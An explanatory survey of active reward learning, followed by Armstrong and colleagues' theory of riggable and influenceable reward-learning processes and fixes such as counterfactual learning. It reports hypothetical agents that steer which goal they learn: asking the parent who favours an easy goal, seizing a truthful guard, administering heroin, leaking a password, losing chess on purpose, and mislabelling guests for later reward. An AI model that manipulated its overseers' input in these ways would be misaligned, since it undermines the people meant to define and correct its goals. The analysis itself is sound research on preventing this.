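The robot solves this by working backwards. With two dinners left, it can earn 6 by acting or 10 − 1 = 9 by asking, so V is 9. With four dinners left, it can earn 6 by acting or 9 − 1 = 8 by asking, so it asks.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a decision-maker that cannot see the whole state of the world. The reward function is the hidden part of the state, and the owner's answers are observations about it. The assistance game also reduces to a POMDP.

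Exact planning takes a lot of computation because the robot needs V for every set of probabilities it might reach. If it has 20 possible questions with two answers each, the next exchange could go 40 ways and the next five could go about 100 million ways. There are even more if the robot also moves around the house between questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that finding the best sequence of questions, where each can depend on the earlier answers, is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their robot therefore looks only one question ahead.

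### Learning more without acting better

Even one step of lookahead takes a lot of computation if the robot must find the best policy after every possible answer. Many methods therefore score a question by its information gain, which is the robot's current uncertainty minus its expected uncertainty after the answer. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ P(R) log₂ P(R), which is 1 bit for two equally likely reward functions and 2 bits for four.

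Information gain avoids the trap in the dinner example, because "Fish or chicken?" gives the robot 1 bit even if it would still heat the soup afterwards. But questions can also score well on information gain even if their answers will never affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot is undecided between dinner and laundry, and doesn't know which of 16 ice creams the owner likes best. The freezer is empty and the shops are shut. Asking about ice cream gives 4 bits and asking about the chores gives 1, so a robot that maximises information gain asks about ice cream. That answer is worth 0 for the evening, while a correct answer about the chores is worth 4.

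*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate measures for learning the reward function and learning a reliable policy. The first measure is information gain about the reward function, which is useful when the reward function itself is of interest, as in research on animal behaviour. A robot using this measure might request demonstrations to find out exactly how bad some states are, even if it already knows to avoid them. A robot using the second measure would not need those demonstrations.

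A small example from Cui and Niekum shows how much the two aims can differ. Their robot learned about rewards on a 5×5 grid by asking each round about the action with the highest expected information gain. They recorded the entropy of its beliefs and its policy loss, or how far its behaviour fell short of the best possible.

| Round | Entropy | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not given | 60% |
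| 1 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 150.42 | 0% |

Between rounds 1 and 2 the entropy fell by about 72, but the policy loss fell by only 4 percentage points. In the last round the policy loss fell from 24% to zero, while the entropy fell by little more than 1. This is a single run, so it shows only that a large drop in one measure can accompany a small drop in the other.

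Information gain also makes it harder to say when to stop. Value of information and the cost of asking are both in units of reward, but information gain is in bits, so someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues subtract such a cost from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop exactly when the result is negative for every question. This rule makes sense for a list of questions fixed in advance, because earlier answers cannot, on average, increase the information that later ones add.

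A robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can still stop too early. Suppose the owner wants one of eight cuisines, either mild or hot, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. "Which cuisine?" gives 3 bits, at a cost equivalent to 3.1 bits. "If you want Thai, mild or hot?" gives only 0.67 bits on average, at a cost of 0.7, because she will usually reply that she doesn't want Thai. Neither question is worth its cost by itself, but once the robot knows the cuisine, the matching follow-up gives a full bit at a cost of 0.7, so the two questions together give 4 bits at a cost of 3.8.

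Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule with 100 simulated users in each of four tasks. The robot stopped asking questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The test measured success in bits, so it provides little evidence about whether the robot stopped at the right time for its task.

### Comparing two trajectories

In the most familiar kind of question in robotics, the robot shows the user two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and asks which is better. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's distance from its goal and its height above the table, so the robot has to learn the weights.

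Earlier methods selected questions whose answers the robot could not predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that one such method, volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a question that asks the user to choose between two identical trajectories. The user can only choose at random, so the robot learns nothing. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is a less extreme example.

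Information gain avoids this mistake because it also equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the user's reward function. The second term is high when the user finds it hard to choose. A question comparing two identical trajectories therefore scores zero, and the best questions are those whose answers the robot cannot predict but the user can give easily.

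Bıyık and colleagues tested this on people. Fifteen participants used a driving simulator and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 used a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

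A choice between two trajectories gives at most 1 bit of information, so it makes sense to start with something more informative. Bıyık and colleagues begin with demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave estimates as accurate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in an arm-reaching task. More demonstrations did not always help, and in the arm task three did worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, since good ones are hard to give in that task.

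Another 15 people trained the real arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They thought the arm did the task better after the second training and preferred that system overall, but they did not find it significantly easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

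### Critiques, proxy rewards and imagined behaviour

Cui and Niekum get more out of each exchange by asking for a critique. The robot proposes one trajectory, and the user divides it into good and bad stretches. The robot then updates the probability of each reward function, multiplying it by the Boltzmann probability of each action in the good stretches and by one minus that probability for each action in the bad ones. The robot can't score every possible trajectory, so it samples reward functions from its posterior, finds an optimal trajectory for each, and proposes the one that should be most informative.

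Cui and Niekum tested the method on 8×8 grids with 8 to 48 features, using 100 grids for each setting and a simulated expert that always labelled correctly. The expert needed about two cuts on average to label all eight steps of a trajectory. An older method that asked for the right action in eight uncertain states learned faster per round at first, but critiques slowly caught up. If marking a cut takes as much effort as demonstrating an action, critiques did better throughout for the same amount of user effort. Cui and Niekum left testing how well real people can critique a robot to a future user study.

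The question can also be about reward functions themselves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent buys the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the agent buys one the next time it shops.

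Inverse reward design, an earlier method, treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a function that produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the situations she tested. But her final choice shows only which flight was best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but when she picks the $8 one, the agent learns how she feels about flying overnight.

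Mindermann and colleagues simulated 20 questions per run in a flight-shopping task and a navigation task, and scored the results in 100 new environments. Even with randomly chosen questions that had few options, the agent did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Questions with many options worked better at the start, when the agent still had to find out what was best. Choosing questions by information gain helped most towards the end, probably because a random question was then unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained. The simulated designer chose from long lists as accurately as from short ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

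All these questions are about situations the robot has met or can easily simulate, but the most useful question may be about something it has never seen and should not try out. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train a model of how the environment works, use it to generate hypothetical trajectories, and ask the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

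They wanted to choose trajectories by value of information but could not compute it, because they would have had to predict how a retrained agent would perform after every possible answer, in a test environment they knew nothing about. Instead, they used four kinds of trajectory. The first causes the most disagreement among several copies of the reward model. The second has the highest predicted reward, so the user can catch behaviour the model overrates. The third has the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger. The fourth differs as much as possible from what the user has already labelled.

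In one test by Reddy and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it in the test. Methods that asked only about real trajectories never learned to recognise the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. The agent that asked about imagined trajectories recognised every unsafe state and never fell in. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour asking about imagined trajectories, and they used simulated users. Their method also did better in a digit-recognition task and a car-racing game. In the racing game, where training and test conditions matched, it did best when the imagined trajectories had to be realistic.

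Recent work has returned to the older method of requesting demonstrations and examines where they should start. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose which complete demonstrations to request, and reports that the heuristic in the one earlier paper on this problem can prevent learning altogether. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers a learner that must choose between kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations from a perfect expert in one environment or a noisy expert in another. It proposes choosing the kind with the highest worst-case information gain, whereas the methods above use the average.

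Computation has become less of an obstacle. Cui and Niekum's method had to re-estimate the posterior twice for every action it might ask about. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, Brown (2025) says that earlier Bayesian methods would take days on tasks with visual input, while his takes a few minutes. He also describes systems that choose among several forms of feedback, and one that determines with high confidence how many demonstrations it needs for a task. The source is a short summary of a talk and gives no experimental figures.

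### Arranging a situation instead of asking

A robot can also learn by changing the situation and watching what the human does. For example, it can leave both the kitchen and the laundry room open and see which one its owner enters. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* studies this approach. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human learns what it is and responds to it as well as she can. By choosing its policy, the robot in effect designs the environment she acts in.

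In the main experiment, the robot and the human share a cart on a 7×7 grid of locked rooms. At every step the robot unlocks two doors, and the human tries to move the cart through one. Three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3 lie on the grid, and only the human knows where. If her route fits many guesses about the prizes, the robot may be able to rule some of them out by unlocking different doors and seeing which way she goes.

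This partly solves the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the robot's policies could create any environment, then for every reward function there would be an environment where the human's best behaviour fits only that function, apart from changes of scale and added constants, which don't affect which behaviour is best. The right environment depends on the reward function, which the robot doesn't know, but the robot can use this result to check any particular guess in a single episode. The paper describes the assumption as very strong, since a robot that can only open doors cannot create every environment.

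After each episode, its practical algorithm keeps only the reward functions under which everything the human has done so far was optimal. It picks one of these, plays the best policy for it and watches the human again, without planning ahead to find informative situations. If a wrong guess leads to a bad policy, the human's behaviour will eventually rule that guess out, provided such mistakes can always show up in what the human does.

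With simulated humans, this robot did clearly better after a few episodes than one that learned only from the first environment. So did a version that used Bayesian inference to learn from humans who made Boltzmann-style mistakes. Further observations in the same environment helped, but much less than observations in new ones. The robot's choice of doors affects where the human goes, but not where the prizes are, so its actions cannot change the reward function it is trying to learn.

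Recent work under the same name drops the assumption that the human and the robot share a goal. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, give the example of a car and a pedestrian who both want to cross a junction safely but are going to different places. The car receives its own reward directly, so it is not uncertain about its own goal, but it has to infer the pedestrian's reward from the way they interact.

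Mao and colleagues' algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner plays its current policy, watches the other party and fits a reward function that makes the observed behaviour as likely as possible. In the outer loop, it adjusts its own side of the model to earn more reward, accounting for how the change would affect the inner loop's result. They prove that a measure of how far the outer loop is from converging shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

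They compared the algorithm with two better-informed methods, one that knew both reward functions and another that learned from demonstrations generated with both. Across four simulated environments, the algorithm's reported scores were within about 6% of those of both methods. When a robot and a human had to navigate around each other, the algorithm scored −21.1, the method that knew both reward functions scored −20.2, and a method that wrongly assumed a shared goal scored −54.2.

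In a task where two agents hide a target from an adversary, the method that assumed a shared goal scored 7.6 for the agents, more than the 5.0 achieved with full knowledge. That higher score may not reflect better learning, because the test also computed the adversary's moves from the reward function that each method had learned, and an adversary with the wrong goal can be easier to beat.

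## When the agent's actions decide what it learns

The robot that chose which doors to unlock could influence where the human went, but not where the prizes were. A robot that takes its goal from people's replies may be able to change that goal by influencing the replies. It would then have a motive to seek an easy goal as well as a correct one.

Armstrong and colleagues isolate this motive with the example of the child who asks one parent for career advice. The child asks either the mother or the father and hears either "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible complete histories. The learning process assigns probability 1 to the banker reward function if the parent says "banker", and to the doctor reward function if the parent says "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues assume that reward is easier to earn by banking, so the banker function gives every history a reward of 10 and the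 doctor function gives every history a reward of 1.

For the child, the value of a policy comes to

V(π) = 10 × P("banker" | π) + 1 × P("doctor" | π).

Nothing the child does after hearing the answer affects its score, so the answer has no value as information in Good's sense. The child still strongly prefers one answer to the other. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother, because it then scores 10 instead of 1.

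The same motive can stop the child from asking at all. Suppose the child knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it can also keep quiet, which leaves the two functions at 50% each. Asking is worth 1 and keeping quiet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child keeps quiet even though it knows what its parents would say.

### Wanting to know and wanting a particular answer

The graph used to explain the value of an unreliable answer also separates these two motives, as Armstrong's post *Rigged reward learning* points out. In the household example, the curve dips in the middle, so the robot gains by learning. Both ends are equally high, so the robot has no reason to prefer one answer. The child's curve is a straight line that rises from 1 at "certainly doctor" to 10 at "certainly banker". It has no dip, so the child gains nothing by learning, but the slope gives the child a reason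 to push towards "banker".

Most tasks would involve some of each. Suppose the washing machine is slow, so that a full laundry earns only 7 even when the owner wants it. The undecided robot still hedges and earns 6. An honest answer raises its expected reward to 8.5, the average of 10 and 7. If it can get the owner to say "dinner", it expects 10, so steering her adds another 1.5.

A robot's desire to learn its goal can also cause problems when it doesn't prefer either answer. The post describes a domestic robot with a switch that sets its goal to tidying or cooking. A human will arrive in an hour and is equally likely to choose either. If the robot's learning process counts whatever the switch shows as correct, setting the switch at random now is as good as waiting for the human's choice, and it lets the robot start work an hour earlier. Each goal still has a 50% chance, but the human no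 longer has any say.

### Three sets of beliefs about the parents

Whether the child can steer its own goal depends on both the rule it follows and its beliefs about its parents. Armstrong and colleagues represent these beliefs as a prior over environments. Each environment is a pair of answers, the mother's and then the father's, so in BD she would say "banker" and he would say "doctor". Every row of this table uses the same learning process, and only the prior changes.

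| The child's prior | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB and DD, 1/4 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, the child has a fact to discover. The world is either one in which both say "banker" or one in which both say "doctor", and asking either parent reveals which. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it always works like this. Formally, there must be some way to assign probabilities P(R | μ) to the reward functions in each environment μ, so that for every complete history h

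P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The last term is the agent's Bayesian posterior over environments. The environment determines the probability of each reward function, and the agent uses its history only to infer which environment it is in. When the parents agree, the assignment gives the banker function probability 1 in BB and the doctor function probability 1 in DD.

No such assignment exists when all four environments are equally likely. If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD with equal probability, and the rule makes the banker function certain. An average of two probabilities is 1 only if both are 1, so the banker function must have probability 1 in BD. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor", it is in DD or BD, and by the same reasoning the doctor function must have probability 1 in BD. The two functions cannot both have probability 1 in the same environment.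 In BD, the correct career therefore depends on which parent the child chooses to ask, not on the environment alone.

All the same, the child with this prior cannot push its goal in either direction. It has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. To state this property in general, Armstrong and colleagues take the average of the reward functions that are still possible after a complete history, weighted by their probabilities. Write it as

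A(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R.

A learning process is unriggable if, after every partial history k, the expected average

Σ_h P(h | k, π) × A(h)

is the same for every policy π, where the sum runs over the complete histories that can follow k. If there are only two candidate functions, this means that the agent cannot change the expected probability of either one. When the child is certain of BD, its choice takes the banker function's probability from 100% to 0%, so the process is riggable. Armstrong's earlier posts call a riggable process "biased".

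Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Whatever an agent does, its expected posterior over environments equals its current beliefs about them. If each environment fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, the agent's expected posterior over reward functions must also equal its current beliefs about them.

### Learning as a fair game

For an unriggable process, the average A makes sense partway through a history as well as at the end. It is the average reward function that the agent now expects to finish with, and no policy has to be specified because every policy gives the same result. It also satisfies a condition at every step. For any partial history k and any next action a,

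A(k) = Σ_o P(o | k, a) × A(k, a, o),

where o is the observation that follows. Mathematicians call a quantity of this kind a martingale. Its expected next value always equals its present value, like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games. An agent may win or lose certainty with each observation, but it cannot expect to move towards a particular goal.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, illustrates the condition with a coin that someone has tossed and left out of sight. Heads makes one reward function correct, and tails the other. An agent that looks has a 50% chance of becoming certain of each function, while an agent that doesn't look stays at 50–50. Either way, the expected probability of each function is 50%. But if the agent can turn the coin to heads before it looks, the expected probability of the heads function rises to 100%.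 This breaks the condition, even though the agent's rule, "start at 50–50 and believe the coin", sounds like ordinary learning.

An agent's learning process can satisfy the averaging condition for one plan and still be riggable. A child that is certain of BD could start with "banker" at 100% if it has decided to ask its mother, or at 0% if it has decided to ask its father, and in either case the probability would never have to change. *Reward function learning the learning process* therefore requires that, in an unriggable process, the agent's current probabilities equal the ones it expects later and do not depend on its policy.

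It is hard to tell by intuition which rules pass. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. It could immediately ask a random guard and take the answer as correct. Or it could work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, ask that guard. The second rule is riggable, even though it seems better. Suppose the AI is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", but death is much easier to maximise. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, so that it never has to accept the answer. A powerful AI could also take control of the truthful guard before asking and force it to answer "death".

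Armstrong counts the hasty rule as proper learning because the answer rules out half of the possible combinations of guard and preference. But half the time the AI asks the lying guard and then serves the wrong preference, even though the learning process is free of manipulation.

Unriggability also makes an agent easier to train. Common algorithms such as Q-learning credit an action with its reward when the reward arrives. That fails if later actions can change which reward function applied earlier. In a version of the household problem from *Reward function learning the learning process*, a robot that can cook or wash also has levers that set its own goal. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, then walk to a lever and set its goal to cooking. The walk earns no reward and only makes the earlier cooking count. An agent with an unriggable learning process ignores its past rewards because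 it cannot raise their expected value.

### Worse by every reward function

Riggability can lead to lower reward as well as unfairness. In the earlier example, the child is certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Suppose both reward functions are reduced by 1 if it asks its mother, perhaps because she lives further away.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
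| Score by the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever function is right. But asking the mother makes the banker function right, which gives the child 9, while asking the father makes the doctor function right, which gives it 1. The child therefore asks its mother. Each row compares the two actions under the same function, but the child's choice of action also determines which row applies.

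Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does so if some other policy is sure to score higher by every reward function the learning process could select, whatever observations follow. The certainty matters because an agent can reasonably accept a lower expected score by every function. Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example with two equally likely reward functions. Doing nothing scores 0 by both. Finding out which function is right and maximising it scores 1 by that function and −2 by the other. By either function alone, the second policy scores −0.5 on average, since half the time the agent will be maximising the other one. It is still the better policy, because it always scores 1 by the function that turns out to be right, while doing nothing scores 0.

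A commenter on the same post tried to give a non-mathematical example, involving heroin. Designers want an agent to ask before it acts, so they make "ask the human whether to do X" always score higher than "do X". The agent can either ask a human about trying heroin or administer it without asking. If it gives the heroin, it will see a look of ecstasy and adopt a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the human will say no, and it will adopt a reward function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking.

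Asking is better by 2 under both functions, as the designers intended. But the agent compares the 5 it will get if it gives the heroin with the 1 it will get if it asks, so it gives the heroin. To prevent this, the bonus for asking would have to be larger than the gap between the two goals, and the designers may not know the size of that gap.

It felt wrong to the commenter that the agent knows how it will update before it acts. This violates the martingale condition, which implies that a Bayesian who already knows tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something should be convinced today. Armstrong replied that the designers want the agent to update on what the human says, but that the agent isn't discovering an independent fact when it does so, because its own actions help to produce the human's words.

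The agent can do this without drugging anyone. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot controls access to the secret parts of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter. It checks that right by asking for a password. As Armstrong and colleagues describe the case, the bot then has a motive to give users the password while nominally asking for it. The bot still asks, but the answer no longer shows whether the user has the right to enter. The "wireheading" in the title usually means an agent's interference with the source of its reward.

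### Why an unriggable agent avoids the sacrifice

Proposition 6 of the 2020 paper rules out this kind of loss for unriggable processes: a policy that maximises V never sacrifices reward with certainty. We can see why from the table above if we suppose that the chance of hearing "banker" is p whichever parent the child asks. Asking the father is then worth 10p + (1 − p), and asking the mother is worth 9p. The father is better by 1 for every p, so the child asks him.

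The general proof compares two policies, one of which is certain to score higher on every reward function. For each function, some threshold lies below every outcome of the better policy and above every outcome of the worse one. In the example, 9.5 works for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function. Since the process is unriggable, both policies give the banker function the same expected probability p. The better policy is worth more than 9.5p + 0.5(1 − p) and the worse one is worth less, so an agent that maximises V never picks the worse one. The full proof extends the thresholds to mixtures of any number of reward functions.

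By Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions could be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The replacement must be affine, meaning that a mixture of two functions becomes the same mixture of their replacements.

The child without a penalty shows how to find such a swap. The new banker function gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new doctor function gives −1 for the mother and 0 for the father. Asking the father is again better by 1 under both. But asking the mother still leads to the banker function and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 0, so the child asks its mother. In the general proof, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point at which two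 actions lead to different expected reward functions and build the same pattern there. The other direction follows from Proposition 6, since relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable.

Theorem 7 shows that a riggable process doesn't protect an agent from throwing reward away, but this doesn't mean that every agent with such a process will do so. It depends on the particular rewards. The original child, for example, loses nothing by asking its mother, because both parents' histories score 10 by the banker function. The theorem is still bad news for a designer who wants the agent to learn the rewards, because that designer can't check them in advance.

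Nor is the agent irrational by its own standard. V is the expected value of a single fixed reward function, which scores each history by the average of whatever the agent would have learned by then:

R*(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

The child who asks its mother is maximising R*. Armstrong and colleagues note that no one can tell from R* alone whether the process behind it is riggable, so they blame the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour. Whether a correctly built Bayesian agent would have a riggable learning process is disputed.

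### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 for a win by white. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and has the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. It would then play white while wanting white not to win, or play black while wanting white to win.

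The swap leaves each reward function with a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can lose on purpose whenever it likes, so if it wins half of its games when it tries, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1. Unriggability fixes how likely each reward function is overall, but the agent can still choose which one applies in which situation. Proposition 6 doesn't help either, because the two reward functions always add up to 1, so no policy can be worse than another by both.

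*Reward function learning the learning process* gives a household example that is less dramatic and perhaps more likely. A robot needs to know whether to cook or wash. It can ask an adult or an infant who answers at random, and the first answer is final. Each answer is equally likely from either of them, so the robot cannot rig the result. It asks the infant because the infant is one square closer.

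This sort of unriggability is also easily lost. The child's chance of hearing "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) if it asks its mother and P(BB) + P(DB) if it asks its father. These are equal only if BD and DB are equally likely, which Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes as a highly specific and unusual situation. Suppose the child reads its mother's diary and raises its probability that she would say "banker" to 80%, but learns nothing about its father. The child can now rig its goal again by asking her, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, against 5.5 for asking him.

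If the child might find the diary, the process was never unriggable, because the definition has to hold after every partial history. A designer who relies on balanced probabilities must therefore also keep the agent from learning anything that would unbalance them. When the parents are certain to agree, a diary does no harm, because it changes the child's expectations of both answers in the same way.

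### The partial converse

Despite these examples, Theorem 4 shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments. The counterpart predicts the same observations after every history and action, and has the same average reward function A(h) after every complete history. A policy's value depends only on these two things, so both processes have the same best policies.

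The construction starts from the average reward function before the agent has done anything. For the child with four equally likely environments, this is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. Hearing "banker" from either parent would shift the average by half of (banker − doctor), and hearing "doctor" would shift it equally in the opposite direction. For each environment, Armstrong and colleagues add the shifts from both parents' answers, including the answer the child will never hear.

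| Environment | Reward function in the counterpart | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor | 14.5 |
| BD | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| DB | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| DD | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker | −3.5 |

We can check this for each history. If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD with equal probability. The average of the two reward functions is the banker function, and their scores, 14.5 and 5.5, average to 10. If the father says "doctor", the child is in BD or DD, and 5.5 and −3.5 average to 1, the doctor function's score. The other two histories work the same way. Each environment now has its own reward function, which the choice of parent cannot change, so the counterpart is uninfluenceable.

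Other functions would also work, because there are more environments than constraints. For example, twice the banker function in BB, twice the doctor function in DD and zero in the other two environments give the same averages.

Sometimes the construction needs environments that could never exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and it then sees both answers. It now knows which of the four environments it is in. BD would need the banker function if the child had picked its mother and the doctor function if it had picked its father, so the construction fails with only these four. Armstrong and colleagues add 12 impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. With all 16 equally likely, the child's observations have the same probabilities as before. Seeing both answers now leaves four environments that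 fit what the child has observed, and their reward functions average to the right one.

Armstrong's 2021 post offers a more natural counterpart, in which a ghost possesses whichever parent the child has chosen and gives its own opinion. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the same four histories occur with the same probabilities as in the original case. But the answer now depends on the ghost's opinion, a fact the child can discover but not change. Finding the ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally, so the process would stay unriggable. Armstrong concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable given any extra information.

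Theorem 4 is thus a result about averages, and it doesn't make the unriggable agent any safer. The best policies are the same, so the chess player's counterpart also loses on purpose. An agent can discover facts about its environment, in the formal sense, that nobody would recognise as what the human wanted. For example, no parent recommended one and a half times banking minus half of medicine.

### When the goal is fixed but the human is not

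Uninfluenceability concerns how the agent gets its reward function, and it places almost no limit on which function the agent gets. *Reward function learning the learning process* warns that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is as uninfluenceable as "learn what the adult wants and do it". "Ask the infant" is also uninfluenceable if the infant's answer always determines the reward function, and so is a rule that never learns anything.

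A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a related objection. Suppose the learning process always gives probability 1 to a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. No action can change this, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that make people smile. For this reason, the commenter thought the 2020 paper's mathematical approach was probably a dead end, and wanted a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

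The example shows that "uninfluenceable" describes the goal, not the person. It is a weaker objection to the definition as a test of whether an agent can choose between its possible goals. The smile-maximiser's reward function would be bad even if a programmer had written it by hand. The agent in the heroin case was given a sensible preference for asking under both of its possible goals, and went wrong only because it could choose between them.

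Removing that choice also makes it harder to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can act on the people who modify it. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must define precisely, in advance, what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Yet one of the main reasons to let an agent learn from people was the chance to correct it after it had started. *Reward function learning the learning process* suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting in exchange for other advantages, and that researchers should find ways to measure and limit it.

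## Ways to stop the agent steering the answer

A designer who wants a robot to learn its goal from people has to keep it from choosing what they teach it. There are several ways to do this, and each has a drawback. Some remove the robot's reason to ask as well as its reason to steer people's answers.

### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their own fix with an example. Suppose a person wrote a reward function an hour ago and sealed it in an envelope, and the agent has to maximise that function. The agent can find out what she wrote but cannot change it, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If she is instead going to write the function an hour from now, the agent can write one itself and put that in the envelope, so the process is highly riggable.

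In the third version, the agent has to maximise the function she would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a note, but it would learn nothing about that function from the forgery. It even has a reason to leave the envelope alone, because her real note is good evidence of what she would have written.

This is a counterfactual learning process. The designer chooses a default policy, such as staying switched off, and the process takes as correct whatever the agent would have learned by following it. Any learning process can become counterfactual in this way. For each possible environment μ, the designer imagines the agent following the default policy π₀ and averages the probabilities that the original process would give to each reward function:

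P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The policy the agent actually follows does not appear in the formula. The agent's real history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

The salmon question shows how this changes the household robot's choices. In the slow washing machine example, dinner is worth 10 if the owner wants it, laundry 7 if she wants that, and the hedge 6. If the robot asks "dinner or laundry?", there is a 60% chance the owner says "dinner". If it asks about using up the salmon, an owner who would have said "dinner" still does, and one who would have said "laundry" gives in and says "dinner" half the time. The robot then hears "dinner" 80% of the time.

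| | Neutral question | Salmon question |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes any reply as final | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Counterfactual robot | 8.8 | 7.4 |

The first robot prefers the salmon question because it makes the easier goal more likely. The counterfactual robot's default policy is to send the neutral message, so its goal is whatever she would have replied to that. If it asks about the salmon and hears "dinner", there is only a 75% chance that she would have given the same answer to the neutral message, so cooking is worth 7.5. If it hears "laundry", it can be sure that she would have given the same answer, and washing is worth 7. The average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.4. That is still more than the 6 it expects without asking, but the leading question is now just less informative than the neutral message.

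The same repair works for the AI that meets a lying guard and a truthful one. *Learning and manipulating learning* suggests treating the answer the truthful guard would have given if the AI had asked him immediately as correct. The AI can then take its time working out which guard is truthful, and it gains nothing by forcing that guard to change his answer later.

### A policy the robot never has to follow

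The default policy can be one nobody would want the robot to carry out. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert. At the door, it decides who gets a wristband marked "18 and over". Later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and -1 for serving someone without one.

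Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of guests look their age. The robot can check a guest's ID, which lowers its reward by 1. If it makes a wrong decision, a human has a 1% chance of catching the mistake, correcting it and fining the robot 1. The robot's expected reward is about 0.5 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults. It gives them to everybody instead, for an expected reward of 0.99, because it can then sell more drinks later.

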